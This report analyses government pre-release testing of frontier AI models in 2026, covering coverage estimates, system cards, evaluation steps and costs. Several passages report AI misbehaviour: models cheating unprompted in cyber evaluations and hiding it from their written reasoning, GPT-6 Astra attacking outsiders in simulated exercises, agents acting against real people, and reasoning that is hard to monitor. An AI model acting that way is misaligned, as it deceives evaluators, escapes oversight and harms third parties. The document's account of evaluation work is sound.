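The Kimi K3 assessment is a borderline case. Moonshot began offering the model to customers on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI and CAISI published their findings four days before that deadline. The assessment did not count as a pre-deployment test, because customers already had access. But it required no agreement with Moonshot, and it came before the deadline for publishing the weights, which could not be reversed. When a Chinese developer sells access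 before it publishes the weights, a quick test can still give some warning. AISI planned to test the model again once the weights were out, on the same basis as its other open-weight evaluations.

### The European Union

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal power to evaluate a model without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this when the Office has asked a developer for information and still cannot tell whether the company is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual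 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, and it is unclear whether the Office has yet used it to evaluate a model. Four months is a short time for a procedure that would normally start with a request for documents. The power is also poorly suited to testing before release. The Act does not require a general-purpose model to pass a government test before it goes on sale, and both situations in Article 92 seem to arise after the Office has found a reason to worry. The power is useful because it could force a reluctant developer to give the Office access to a model already on the market, but it does not entitle the Office to test each model before launch.

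### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, tests frontier models, but the tests it has published were of models already on the market. On 2 October 2026 it compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and concluded that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. On 30 October it followed up with a test of GLM-5.3, which had been out for 11 weeks. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes both tests.

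The institute used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in browsers such as Google Chrome. For each weakness, a model writes attack code and submits it to a program that runs the code and scores the result from 0 to 16. A model gets full marks for making the target run any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. This was surprising for a newer model with a reputation for being good at hacking, so the staff read the logs. They found that GLM-5.3 had never sent anything to the scoring program in 32 of the 41 tasks.

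They changed three settings for handling the model's reasoning in the software that connects the model to the test, then tried again. GLM-5.3 now averaged 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. It reached the most advanced level on eight tasks, while Opus 4.8 did so on one and GLM-5.2 on none. A tally of completed tests would have recorded the first attempt as a success, even though its result was badly wrong.

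CAISI had published a score of about 9.8 for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, taking the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. The Japanese test was a valuable check on that result, but it did not add to the number of models governments have tested. Adding up several countries' tests overstates that number, because the countries tend to test the same few models.

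In November 2026, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported that Japan would also ask American AI firms for early access to data on software vulnerabilities. This data would help defenders fix their software, but it is different from access to an unreleased model.

### Other institutes and their joint exercises

There is less public evidence about tests before release in Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Germany, France and India. It is safer to treat their numbers as unknown than as zero, since AISI itself kept most of its results private for two years. Britain has often helped other countries set up their institutes, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and several countries have formal links with AISI. AISI announced a partnership with France's national computing research institute, Inria, in February 2024 and one with Canada's institute that May.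 In May 2026 it agreed to work with the Australian institute on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings, and in June the British and German governments issued a joint statement on AI safety and security. AISI's short descriptions of these arrangements mention research and cooperation but not early access to particular models.

Many of these countries also work together through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint exercises to improve testing methods rather than to assess new models. An exercise in July 2025, for example, covered how to test AI agents for leaking sensitive information, committing fraud and carrying out cyberattacks. Teams in different countries give the same model, which need not be new, the same tasks. If their results differ, they learn that the instructions, the scoring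 or the language of the test needs work.

The network continued this work by publishing areas of agreement and open questions about evaluation in February 2026, before the AI summit in India, and by meeting in Seoul in July. Common methods could eventually let one institute rely on another's results and free its own staff to test something else. For now, an exercise increases coverage only if a developer has supplied an unreleased model for it.

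### China

China's nearest counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing research bodies that made its international debut in early 2025. It is unclear whether the association has tested any model before release.

The Chinese government does require a different kind of check. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees this process, which is compulsory, unlike the agreements that AISI and CAISI depend on. But it mainly covers what a chatbot says, especially about politics, and applies to services for the Chinese public, so a developer could satisfy the regulator and still publish the weights of a model that writes working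 code for cyberattacks.

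## Matching tests to releases

The running totals do not show which models the institutes tested or when, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of releases tested before launch. The alternative is to check each release for evidence that a government tested it before launch. For the year to November 2026, this method confirms pre-launch tests of five of the 11 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but only six of their 35 releases overall. Both figures are minimums, because the evidence on most of the other releases is missing or unclear.

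### The procedure

The best place to start is the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. The institutes' own reports come next, since they sometimes cover tests that the card leaves out. News reports are most useful for learning that a developer refused or delayed access, which neither side is likely to advertise. Each release then gets one of four marks:

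- before release, if a government body tested the model, or a near-final version, before customers had it
- only after release
- not tested, if the developer, the institute or reliable reporting confirms that no test took place
- unknown, if the evidence does not settle the matter

The tester and the risks covered also need recording, because the marks alone hide large differences between tests.

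Most mistakes in matching tests to releases come from dates. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the upgraded Claude Sonnet 3.5 in a limited period before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, according to their report, which the reference site Longterm Wiki reproduces. They published the report on 19 November, four weeks after the release, so its date makes the test look as if it came after release. Their joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December and covered cyber and biological abilities, among others, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pre-Deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model*.

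System cards have the opposite problem, because developers revise them after launch and could add a test done after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September and revised it on three dates that month. The card's change log does not list AISI's results among the additions, so they were presumably in the original version, and the test counts as pre-release.

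A score published after a model's release shows that the model had been tested by then, but not whether it was tested before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, for example, also gives AISI's cyber scores for GPT-5.4. AISI had therefore tested GPT-5.4 by 23 April, but the model had launched seven weeks earlier, so GPT-5.4 should be marked "unknown".

Some models also have more than one release date. OpenAI showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before launch and, at the government's request, first offered it to a small group of trusted partners. The general release followed on 9 July, with a card that includes AISI's results, but AISI may have done some of its testing while the partners were already using the model. The count of releases uses the July date, so the test is classed as early. A stricter reader could use the partner release date and class it as unknown.

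### Twenty matches

The table applies these rules to the two joint tests of 2024, to the best-documented recent releases, and to some important gaps. An alignment test checks whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. A monitorability test checks how well an observer could notice misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning and actions.

| Release | Launch | Government test | Tester and risks covered |
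|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (upgraded) | Oct 2024 | Before | AISI and CAISI jointly: several areas |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Before | AISI and CAISI jointly: cyber, biology and others |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Before | AISI: alignment; CAISI: biology |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Before | CAISI: biology |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | Unknown | AISI: cyber, date unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | Unknown | AISI: cyber, date unclear |
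| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | Before | AISI: cyber, safeguards; CAISI: cyber, biology |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | By Apr 2026 | Only after | AISI: cyber; CAISI: areas not recorded here |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | Jun 2026 | Before | AISI: vulnerabilities; CAISI: date unclear |
| GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | Only after | AISI and Japan: cyber; CAISI: cyber and general ability |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | Before | AISI: alignment, monitorability, safeguards |
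| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | Only after | AISI and CAISI jointly: cyber |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | Before | AISI: cyber |
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | Sep 2026 | Unknown | AISI had no early access; US unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | Before | AISI: alignment, monitorability |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | Unknown | AISI reportedly had to wait; US unclear |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Sep 2026 | Unknown | AISI reportedly had to wait; US unclear |
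| Claude Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | Nov 2026 | Unknown | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | Unknown | Unclear |
| Recent Gemini and Grok models | 2026 | Unknown | Unclear |

GPT-5.5 has the fullest record. Both institutes received two saved versions of the model, one that represented the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. AISI gave GPT-5.5 five attempts at each of its expert-level cyber tasks, and the model solved 90.5 percent of them at least once, compared with 71.4 percent for GPT-5.4. In one of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. CAISI's specialists worked with the model by hand and found it only marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex.

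AISI's report on GPT-5.5 has slightly different numbers from the card. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two completed network attacks in ten attempts, and an average pass rate of 71.4 percent on expert tasks, compared with 66.7 percent for single attempts in the card. AISI may have continued testing after OpenAI took its results for the card. The same report includes a score for Claude Opus 4.7, which had been out for less than three weeks, so that test too could have started before or after launch.

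The evidence for Anthropic's models is mostly brief. AISI describes testing a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5 for alignment. Anthropic lists this work in the model's card, along with biological red-teaming with CAISI, and lists red-teaming with CAISI again under the biological results in the card for Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic reported that AISI had tested Claude Opus 5 on its simulated networks, even though Opus 5 was weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, which was already in use.

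The September releases are harder to classify. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the institute's director acknowledged this. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all came out on 22 September. The White House had reportedly asked that AISI wait until American authorities had tested them, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had confirmed this when Kelly (2026) wrote about the request in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

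None of these four is marked "not tested", because an American agency may have tested them first. A senior official told Politico that reviewing models before Britain did "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is literally true, the US government examined every American flagship at some point, but a review could be much less thorough than a test and might not have involved CAISI.

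Whether Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models were tested before release is unknown for a different reason. AISI doesn't identify either as a tested model in its list of published work, but it leaves the models unnamed in some entries, such as the one for its March 2026 test of seven models. AISI expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and CAISI has testing agreements with both companies. It is therefore quite possible that Gemini and Grok were tested before release, but there is no confirmed example to count.

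Governments tested the open-weight models DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 only after customers could use them, although the findings on Kimi K3 came before the deadline for releasing its weights.

### Coverage under each count

The six confirmed early tests in the year to November 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. All but Opus 5 were flagships at release. The low estimate below counts every unknown release as untested, and the high estimate counts them all as tested. The middle column adds four models that AISI tested at an unclear date: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

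| Releases counted | Number | Low | Low plus tests with unclear dates | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic: narrow | 11 | 45% | 64% | 100% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: middle and wide | 35 | 17% | 29% | 100% |
| Ten developers: narrow | about 20 | 25% | 35% | 100% |
| Ten developers: middle | about 65 | 9% | 15% | 100% |
| Ten developers: wide | about 90 | 7% | 11% | 96% |

The low estimates are certainly too low for the ten developers, because they include no tested models from eight companies, although evidence is missing for most of those eight. The totals for the ten are also rough.

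A few judgements affect the low estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic too. Classifying GPT-5.6 Sol as unknown would reduce the narrow figure from 45 to 36 percent. Only Sol, the flagship of the three GPT-5.6 models, is counted as tested by AISI. If AISI also tested the other two, Terra and Luna, the middle figure rises from 17 to 23 percent.

The high estimates are more believable for flagships than for other models. CAISI has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that cover their major new models, and the official's remark suggests that the US government at least looks at all of them. But testing 100 percent of the 35 would mean testing GPT-5.4 nano and several minor updates too. At its past rate, AISI could have tested at most 60 percent of the 35. For the wide count, the high estimate excludes only the four open-weight models with known late tests (the three in the table and GLM-5.3). It seems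 likely that governments tested none of the roughly 25 open-weight releases early, since many come from Chinese developers with no announced agreement. In that case, the maximum falls to about 72 percent.

Governments therefore probably tested most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models before release, and a minority of other models. The evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

### Where coverage is high and low

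The biggest difference is between flagships and other models. Of the 24 releases from OpenAI and Anthropic that were not flagships, only one (4 percent), Claude Opus 5, has a confirmed early test. Some of this gap is sensible, because an institute with few staff can reasonably skip a model that does not advance a company's capability frontier if it has already tested a stronger one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model does not advance the company's frontier, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.8.

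That reasoning doesn't extend to specialised models. GPT-5.6 Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber and OpenAI's two biology models are not flagships, but they are built for the areas that worry governments most, and it is unknown whether governments tested any of them before release. The 35 releases also leave out updates to existing models. In August, for example, OpenAI published a card for updated GPT-5.6 models, which kept the original safeguards. Counting such updates would probably lower coverage further.

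The two leading companies have similar records. Three of OpenAI's six flagships have confirmed early tests, as do two of Anthropic's five. Across all releases, the figures are 3 of 22 for OpenAI and 3 of 13 for Anthropic. OpenAI's share is lower mostly because it releases many small and specialised models, and three more confirmed tests would put it ahead of Anthropic.

Coverage also depends on where the developer is. Every confirmed pre-release test has been of an American closed model. Government testers give Chinese models a good deal of attention, but only after release. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so pre-release coverage is lowest for the models whose release developers cannot undo.

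AISI tested five of the six models with confirmed early tests and CAISI two; GPT-5.5 was the only one they both tested. No other country's institute has a confirmed early test in the period. By these figures, Britain tests more American models before release than the United States does, though CAISI's figure is probably the least reliable in the count.

### What silence in a system card means

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI's work was good enough for two competing developers to include in their own documents. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as tested because Anthropic's card describes the evaluations as "pre-deployment".

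It is poor evidence that CAISI did nothing, because a list of vulnerabilities records what testers found, and an institute could run a long test of a model's knowledge of biology without finding any vulnerability to report. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline on 12 June. Anthropic had launched the model on 9 June, so the test could have been just before or just after release. Two people familiar with CAISI's role also told Transformer that the centre was still testing frontier models.

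Anthropic included CAISI's work in its earlier cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and OpenAI gave it a section in the card for GPT-5.5 in April. The cards that Transformer examined came out in June and July, around the time the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The instruction may also have discouraged developers from printing CAISI's results, but two cards are too few to establish this, and CAISI may have found less than AISI did.

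A card may also omit a test for more ordinary reasons. The results may be classified, the institute may finish too late for the developer to include them, or the developer may decide that a short summary is enough. A card's table of contents can also leave out a test that the card describes. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists three sections on AISI's tests and none on CAISI's, but it does not list the subsections on cyber and biological abilities. The GPT-5.5 card includes CAISI's cyber test in those subsections.

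Developers write these cards themselves, and they have no common rule for reporting government tests. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a research organisation, has compared how transparent and verifiable several developers' cards are, as Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes. Coverage would be much easier to measure if a simple standard had each card list every government tester, the dates of access and the risks covered. The cards would not need to reveal any results.

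### Coverage and depth

A release counts as tested even if the institute examined only one risk. Coverage is much lower for each particular kind of test. Only one of the 11 flagships (9 percent), GPT-5.5, has a confirmed government cyber test before release. Including GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, whose cyber tests have unclear dates, would raise that to three (27 percent). Two flagships have confirmed biology tests, two have confirmed alignment tests, and none has confirmed tests in all three areas.

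A test of one version of a model may also provide little information about another. For example, finding a way past the safeguards on Fable 5 doesn't show who could misuse Mythos 5, a version of the same model that has the relevant safeguards lifted and relies on restricted access instead.

A single mark for GPT-6 Astra leaves out what AISI found and which tests it could not finish. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in the company's framework. Before release, AISI tested whether Astra would attack outsiders during simulated cyber exercises. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI also found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with about four minutes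 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes Astra harder to monitor. AISI had limited time and could not finish its tests of how easily Astra could be monitored while working as an agent.

These findings are valuable, but they concern how Astra behaves and how well people can monitor it. They do not measure its ability to break into well-defended systems, the ability behind the "Critical" rating. The outside tester of that ability in OpenAI's card is Irregular, a private security company. Irregular set Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven in the hardest tier. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested Astra's biological abilities, and four private organisations tried to get past its safeguards.

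## What one test takes

A pre-deployment test has several steps, some of which cannot start until others finish. The testers get access to the model, connect it to tools, work out how to get its best performance, run the tests, read the records of what the model did, and report to the developer and the government. Computers do most of the work of running the tests and can handle many tasks at once. The steps before and after the runs need skilled people and take more work with each generation of models.

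### Access and setup

An institute first has to agree with the developer on which version of the model it will test and what its staff can see. Developers treat AISI as a trusted testing partner and let it switch off the filters that block help with cyberattacks, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. But AISI could not see the full written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves both out of part of its analysis. AISI's researchers also get no information about how developers trained their models, according to a New York Times article that The Star republished. Much of this step is waiting, during which testers can prepare tests that would suit any model.

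Next, the testers connect the model to the software that lets it act, and put it in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment that limits the model's access to outside systems. Different teams can set up the cyber and biology tests at the same time, but a mistake at this stage can invalidate the results. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test so badly that no model could have solved it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a fault in a simulated network's router gave models an easier starting position than AISI had intended. Such mistakes can make a model look stronger than it is, or weaker, as GLM-5.3 did in Japan's first test. Testers often discover them only after a full round of runs, which they then have to repeat.

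### Elicitation

Elicitation means prompting, equipping and tuning a model so that a test shows the most the model can do. Without it, a low score is hard to interpret because, as AISI points out, a pass rate doesn't show whether the model could have solved more tasks with more engineering. That engineering can make a large difference. In late 2024, the best agent software from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, by almost 40 percent compared with the best model using only basic software. AISI reported in December 2025 that this advantage seemed to be shrinking, though it could not tell why.

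This step is hard to speed up by adding people, because each attempt depends on what the testers learned from the last one. Testers stop when further changes no longer help or when they run out of time. If they run out of time, the model may be able to do more than the result shows.

### Running the tests

Once the model works properly, question sets, expert red-teaming and simulated networks can all run at the same time, because they need different staff.

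The question sets need the least attention from staff. AISI has one set for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions, and it normally repeats each task ten times per model. That would make at least 5,600 answers per model, but grading is automatic, so staff mainly have to check that it is sound.

Expert red-teaming takes more of people's time, even with some automation. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make a biological weapon, AISI's red team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The team, led by Xander Davies, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Several specialists can work on a model at once, each on a different risk or way past the safeguards, but they need to share their findings because a trick that works for one subject may work for others.

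Simulated networks take the most computer time. AISI's hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. A model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and AISI's only instruction is to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra.

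Testers can start 12 runs at once, so all 12 need not take much longer than one. But they cannot split a single run between machines to finish it sooner, because each step of an attack depends on the one before. A 42.6-hour run takes about a quarter of a week. If the first round reveals a fault in the setup, the testers lose that time and have to start again.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the record of everything a model wrote and did during a run. Testers read transcripts to find out why a model succeeded or failed, which its score does not show. A model may fail because of a refusal, a broken tool or a bug, or succeed by taking a shortcut.

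AISI's automated tests of a model such as o1 produce thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, according to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. In one case study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts. A person who spent only ten minutes on each would need about 1,065 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. Testers can shorten this by dividing the transcripts among many people, using software to pick out those that most need a human reader, and starting to read while other runs are still going.

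This step is essential because models sometimes cheat. AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that breaks the rules of a task or goes outside its scope, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. In July 2026 it reported finding unprompted attempts to cheat in all its cyber capability evaluations, and from every model it had checked. GPT-5.4 tried in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The figure was 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI regards these results as minimums because it used another language model to detect the attempts, and that model may have missed some.

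A score that includes successful cheating would overstate what a model can do. Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable, since models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, which delays them, and says that to the best of its knowledge none includes undetected cheating. In the worst case, cheating can make a test worthless. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

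### Reporting the results

Testers can report a weakness to the developer as soon as they find it, while other tests continue. Davies told The New York Times that companies then try to fix the problem and report back. Testers need to test the fix too, because it may block the trick they used but not similar ones. If the developer finishes the fix the day before launch, there may be no time to check it.

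Reports to government need more explanation because officials need to know how far a result applies to the real world. The Zero Energy results, for example, came with a long list of caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and some standard Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A public report can wait until after launch, but the developer and the government need the main findings earlier to act on them.

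### How long testers get

The test window is the time between an institute getting access to a model and the model's release. Published accounts of tests on unreleased models are vague about its length. AISI and CAISI described the time they had to test the upgraded Claude Sonnet 3.5 only as limited, and AISI had too little time to finish testing GPT-6 Astra. Other dates give a rough idea of how quickly the institutes can work.

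| Model | Tester | Period measured | Days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Announcement to published findings | 6 | New York Times, in The Star |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | First sale to published findings | 7 | NIST |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Launch to published findings | 14 | Zorz |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Release to end of assessment | 22 | NIST |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Release to published findings | 34 | Fasano and colleagues |

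None of these periods is the exact time spent testing. AISI may have had access to Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra before their launches, in which case its tests took longer than the table suggests. The Chinese models give a better estimate of testing time, because the institutes did not need the developers' permission and probably started at or after release. The institutes took at most a week for a preliminary check of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, and CAISI took up to about three weeks for a broader assessment of GLM-5.2.

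OpenAI launched a model about every three weeks on average over the past year. An institute that tested each one for three weeks would finish just as the next arrived, and it would still have Anthropic's models to test. The US government's plan for access up to 30 days before release would leave enough time for a test like the one of GLM-5.2, if developers gave access that early.

### Why each model takes more work

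An agent's performance depends partly on how much computation testers let it use. They usually limit this by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that reaches the limit has to stop, even if it was close to a solution. AISI and the private security company Irregular showed in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large token limits to see what recent models can do in cyber tests.

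Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended this work to software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. AISI tested how models' scores changed as it raised the token limit. On cyber tasks, it measured the "80 percent time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes four times out of five. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. About 8 percent of the cyber tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more. On software tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

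The effect was stronger for newer models, so a test with a fixed token limit gets less accurate over time. The trend in cyber ability over the past year was about 60 percent steeper when measured with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A government that relied on the lower limit would underestimate both the latest model's ability and the speed of progress.

With a limit 20 times higher, a run that uses all of it costs 20 times as much. The limits will probably have to keep rising, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human needs for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. AISI had earlier estimated that models' cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, which is about two and a half doublings a year. If both patterns continue,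 testing a model at the edge of its ability will need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. This is only a rough projection, because the relationship varies a lot between tasks and could weaken as models become more efficient.

In November 2026, METR reported that AI capabilities were also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Public models could now complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, so METR had to add much longer tasks than those in its original set. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. One attempt at a 27-hour task would take a skilled person more than three working days, and METR would want several attempts to get a reliable figure.

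AI cannot yet replace the people who design new tests, though this may change quickly. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AISI has had the same problem with its simulated networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. GPT-5.5 also completed it later that month. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a series of harder networks that AISI then built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest had stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but both Astra models solved it in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2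 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". A network that a model always defeats shows only that model's minimum ability and cannot show whether the next model is better.

Better safeguards also make models more work to test. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of harmful request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's.

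### What is getting cheaper

Institutes can reuse tests they built for earlier models. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI's first sets of tests took thousands of hours to build, but that AISI could then run several testing exercises at once on different families of models. Reuse also lets institutes run a shorter test on a minor update. They need new tests once models become too capable for the old ones.

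AISI has also released many of its tools for free, so other governments don't have to write their own. After Inspect, it published dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and its sandboxing tools in August 2025. According to AISI, in 2026 it added parts of the engineering behind its research platform, along with Inspect Scout and Transect, which help staff analyse transcripts. The transcript tools may be the most valuable, because they save time for people who could be designing the next test.

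Another tool, optstop, reduces the number of runs. Testers normally decide in advance how many times to repeat each task, which wastes runs when it's clear early on that the model always succeeds or always fails. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that optstop updates its estimate of a model's performance as results come in. It stops when the range of likely values is narrow enough or has stopped changing, and otherwise completes all the planned runs. It also requires more evidence when a model seems to succeed less than 1 percent of the time, because a rare success at a dangerous task may be the most important result of the test.

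In AISI's trials, optstop saved between 57 and 97 percent of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. The trials used public benchmarks, such as sets of maths and science questions. AISI warns that savings may be smaller for tests with few planned runs, and long agent tests often have few.

Even large savings may not offset the cost of rising token limits. If each run costs 20 times as much and optstop removes 57 percent of the runs, the total cost is still 8.6 times as high as before. If it removes 97 percent, the total cost is 40 percent lower than before. Optstop doesn't shorten individual runs, so it saves more money than time when they run in parallel. AISI is trying to use cheaper runs to predict how models would perform with large token limits, which could save both money and time.

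### Why computing is a small part of the cost

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, all 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. The median run for GPT-6 Astra, which launched 11 weeks earlier, cost $429, so the newer model was about 60 percent cheaper.

The staff time behind those runs cost far more. Experts spent five months building Zero Energy, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. One person working on the network for five months at half that salary would have cost about $40,000, or 20 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs. The real figure must be higher, because the US security company SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC helped review its design. AISI can spread this cost over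 every model it tests on Zero Energy, but it has to repeat the setup, elicitation, transcript reading and reporting for each one.

Computing could become a serious expense for the longest tasks. AISI estimates that agents need billions of tokens for work that would take a person a week. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost about $2.30 per million tokens, so a run of one billion tokens would cost about $2,300. Running fifty such tasks ten times each would cost more than $1 million per model. Prices may well fall, but a tool like optstop would be important at that scale.

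### The 2026 pause

After AI agents acted against real people and organisations, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about nine weeks. The pause ran from 28 July, when AISI discovered the incident and stopped all related evaluations, to the announcement on 1 October.

AISI monitors tests as they run and has tightened internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test. It also reassessed the design of its tests and the environments they run in, and added checks that a model can solve each task in the way the designers intended. These changes should make testing safer, but they permanently add work to the setup of each test.

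Multiple AISI teams worked on the changes, with support from the NCSC. Staff had also reviewed all 122 runs of the test in which the incident happened, using software and expert reading, and AISI was auditing older tests for similar behaviour. Staff cannot test new models during the hours they spend on this work.

OpenAI and Anthropic made nine of their 35 releases for the year during those nine weeks. One was GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model built for cyber work, which was the subject of the paused tests. Access was also harder to get for part of that time. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks" after separate incidents in July. Anthropic announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed, and launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the next day.

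## How many people and how much money full coverage would take

A government would need about five teams of testers, or roughly 100 people, to test almost every OpenAI and Anthropic release before launch. An institute with that many testers would cost something like $95 million a year. AISI's budget is close to that, while CAISI's is about a tenth of it. The estimate's weakest assumption is the size of a team, and its most generous is that developers always give access in time.

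### How many teams

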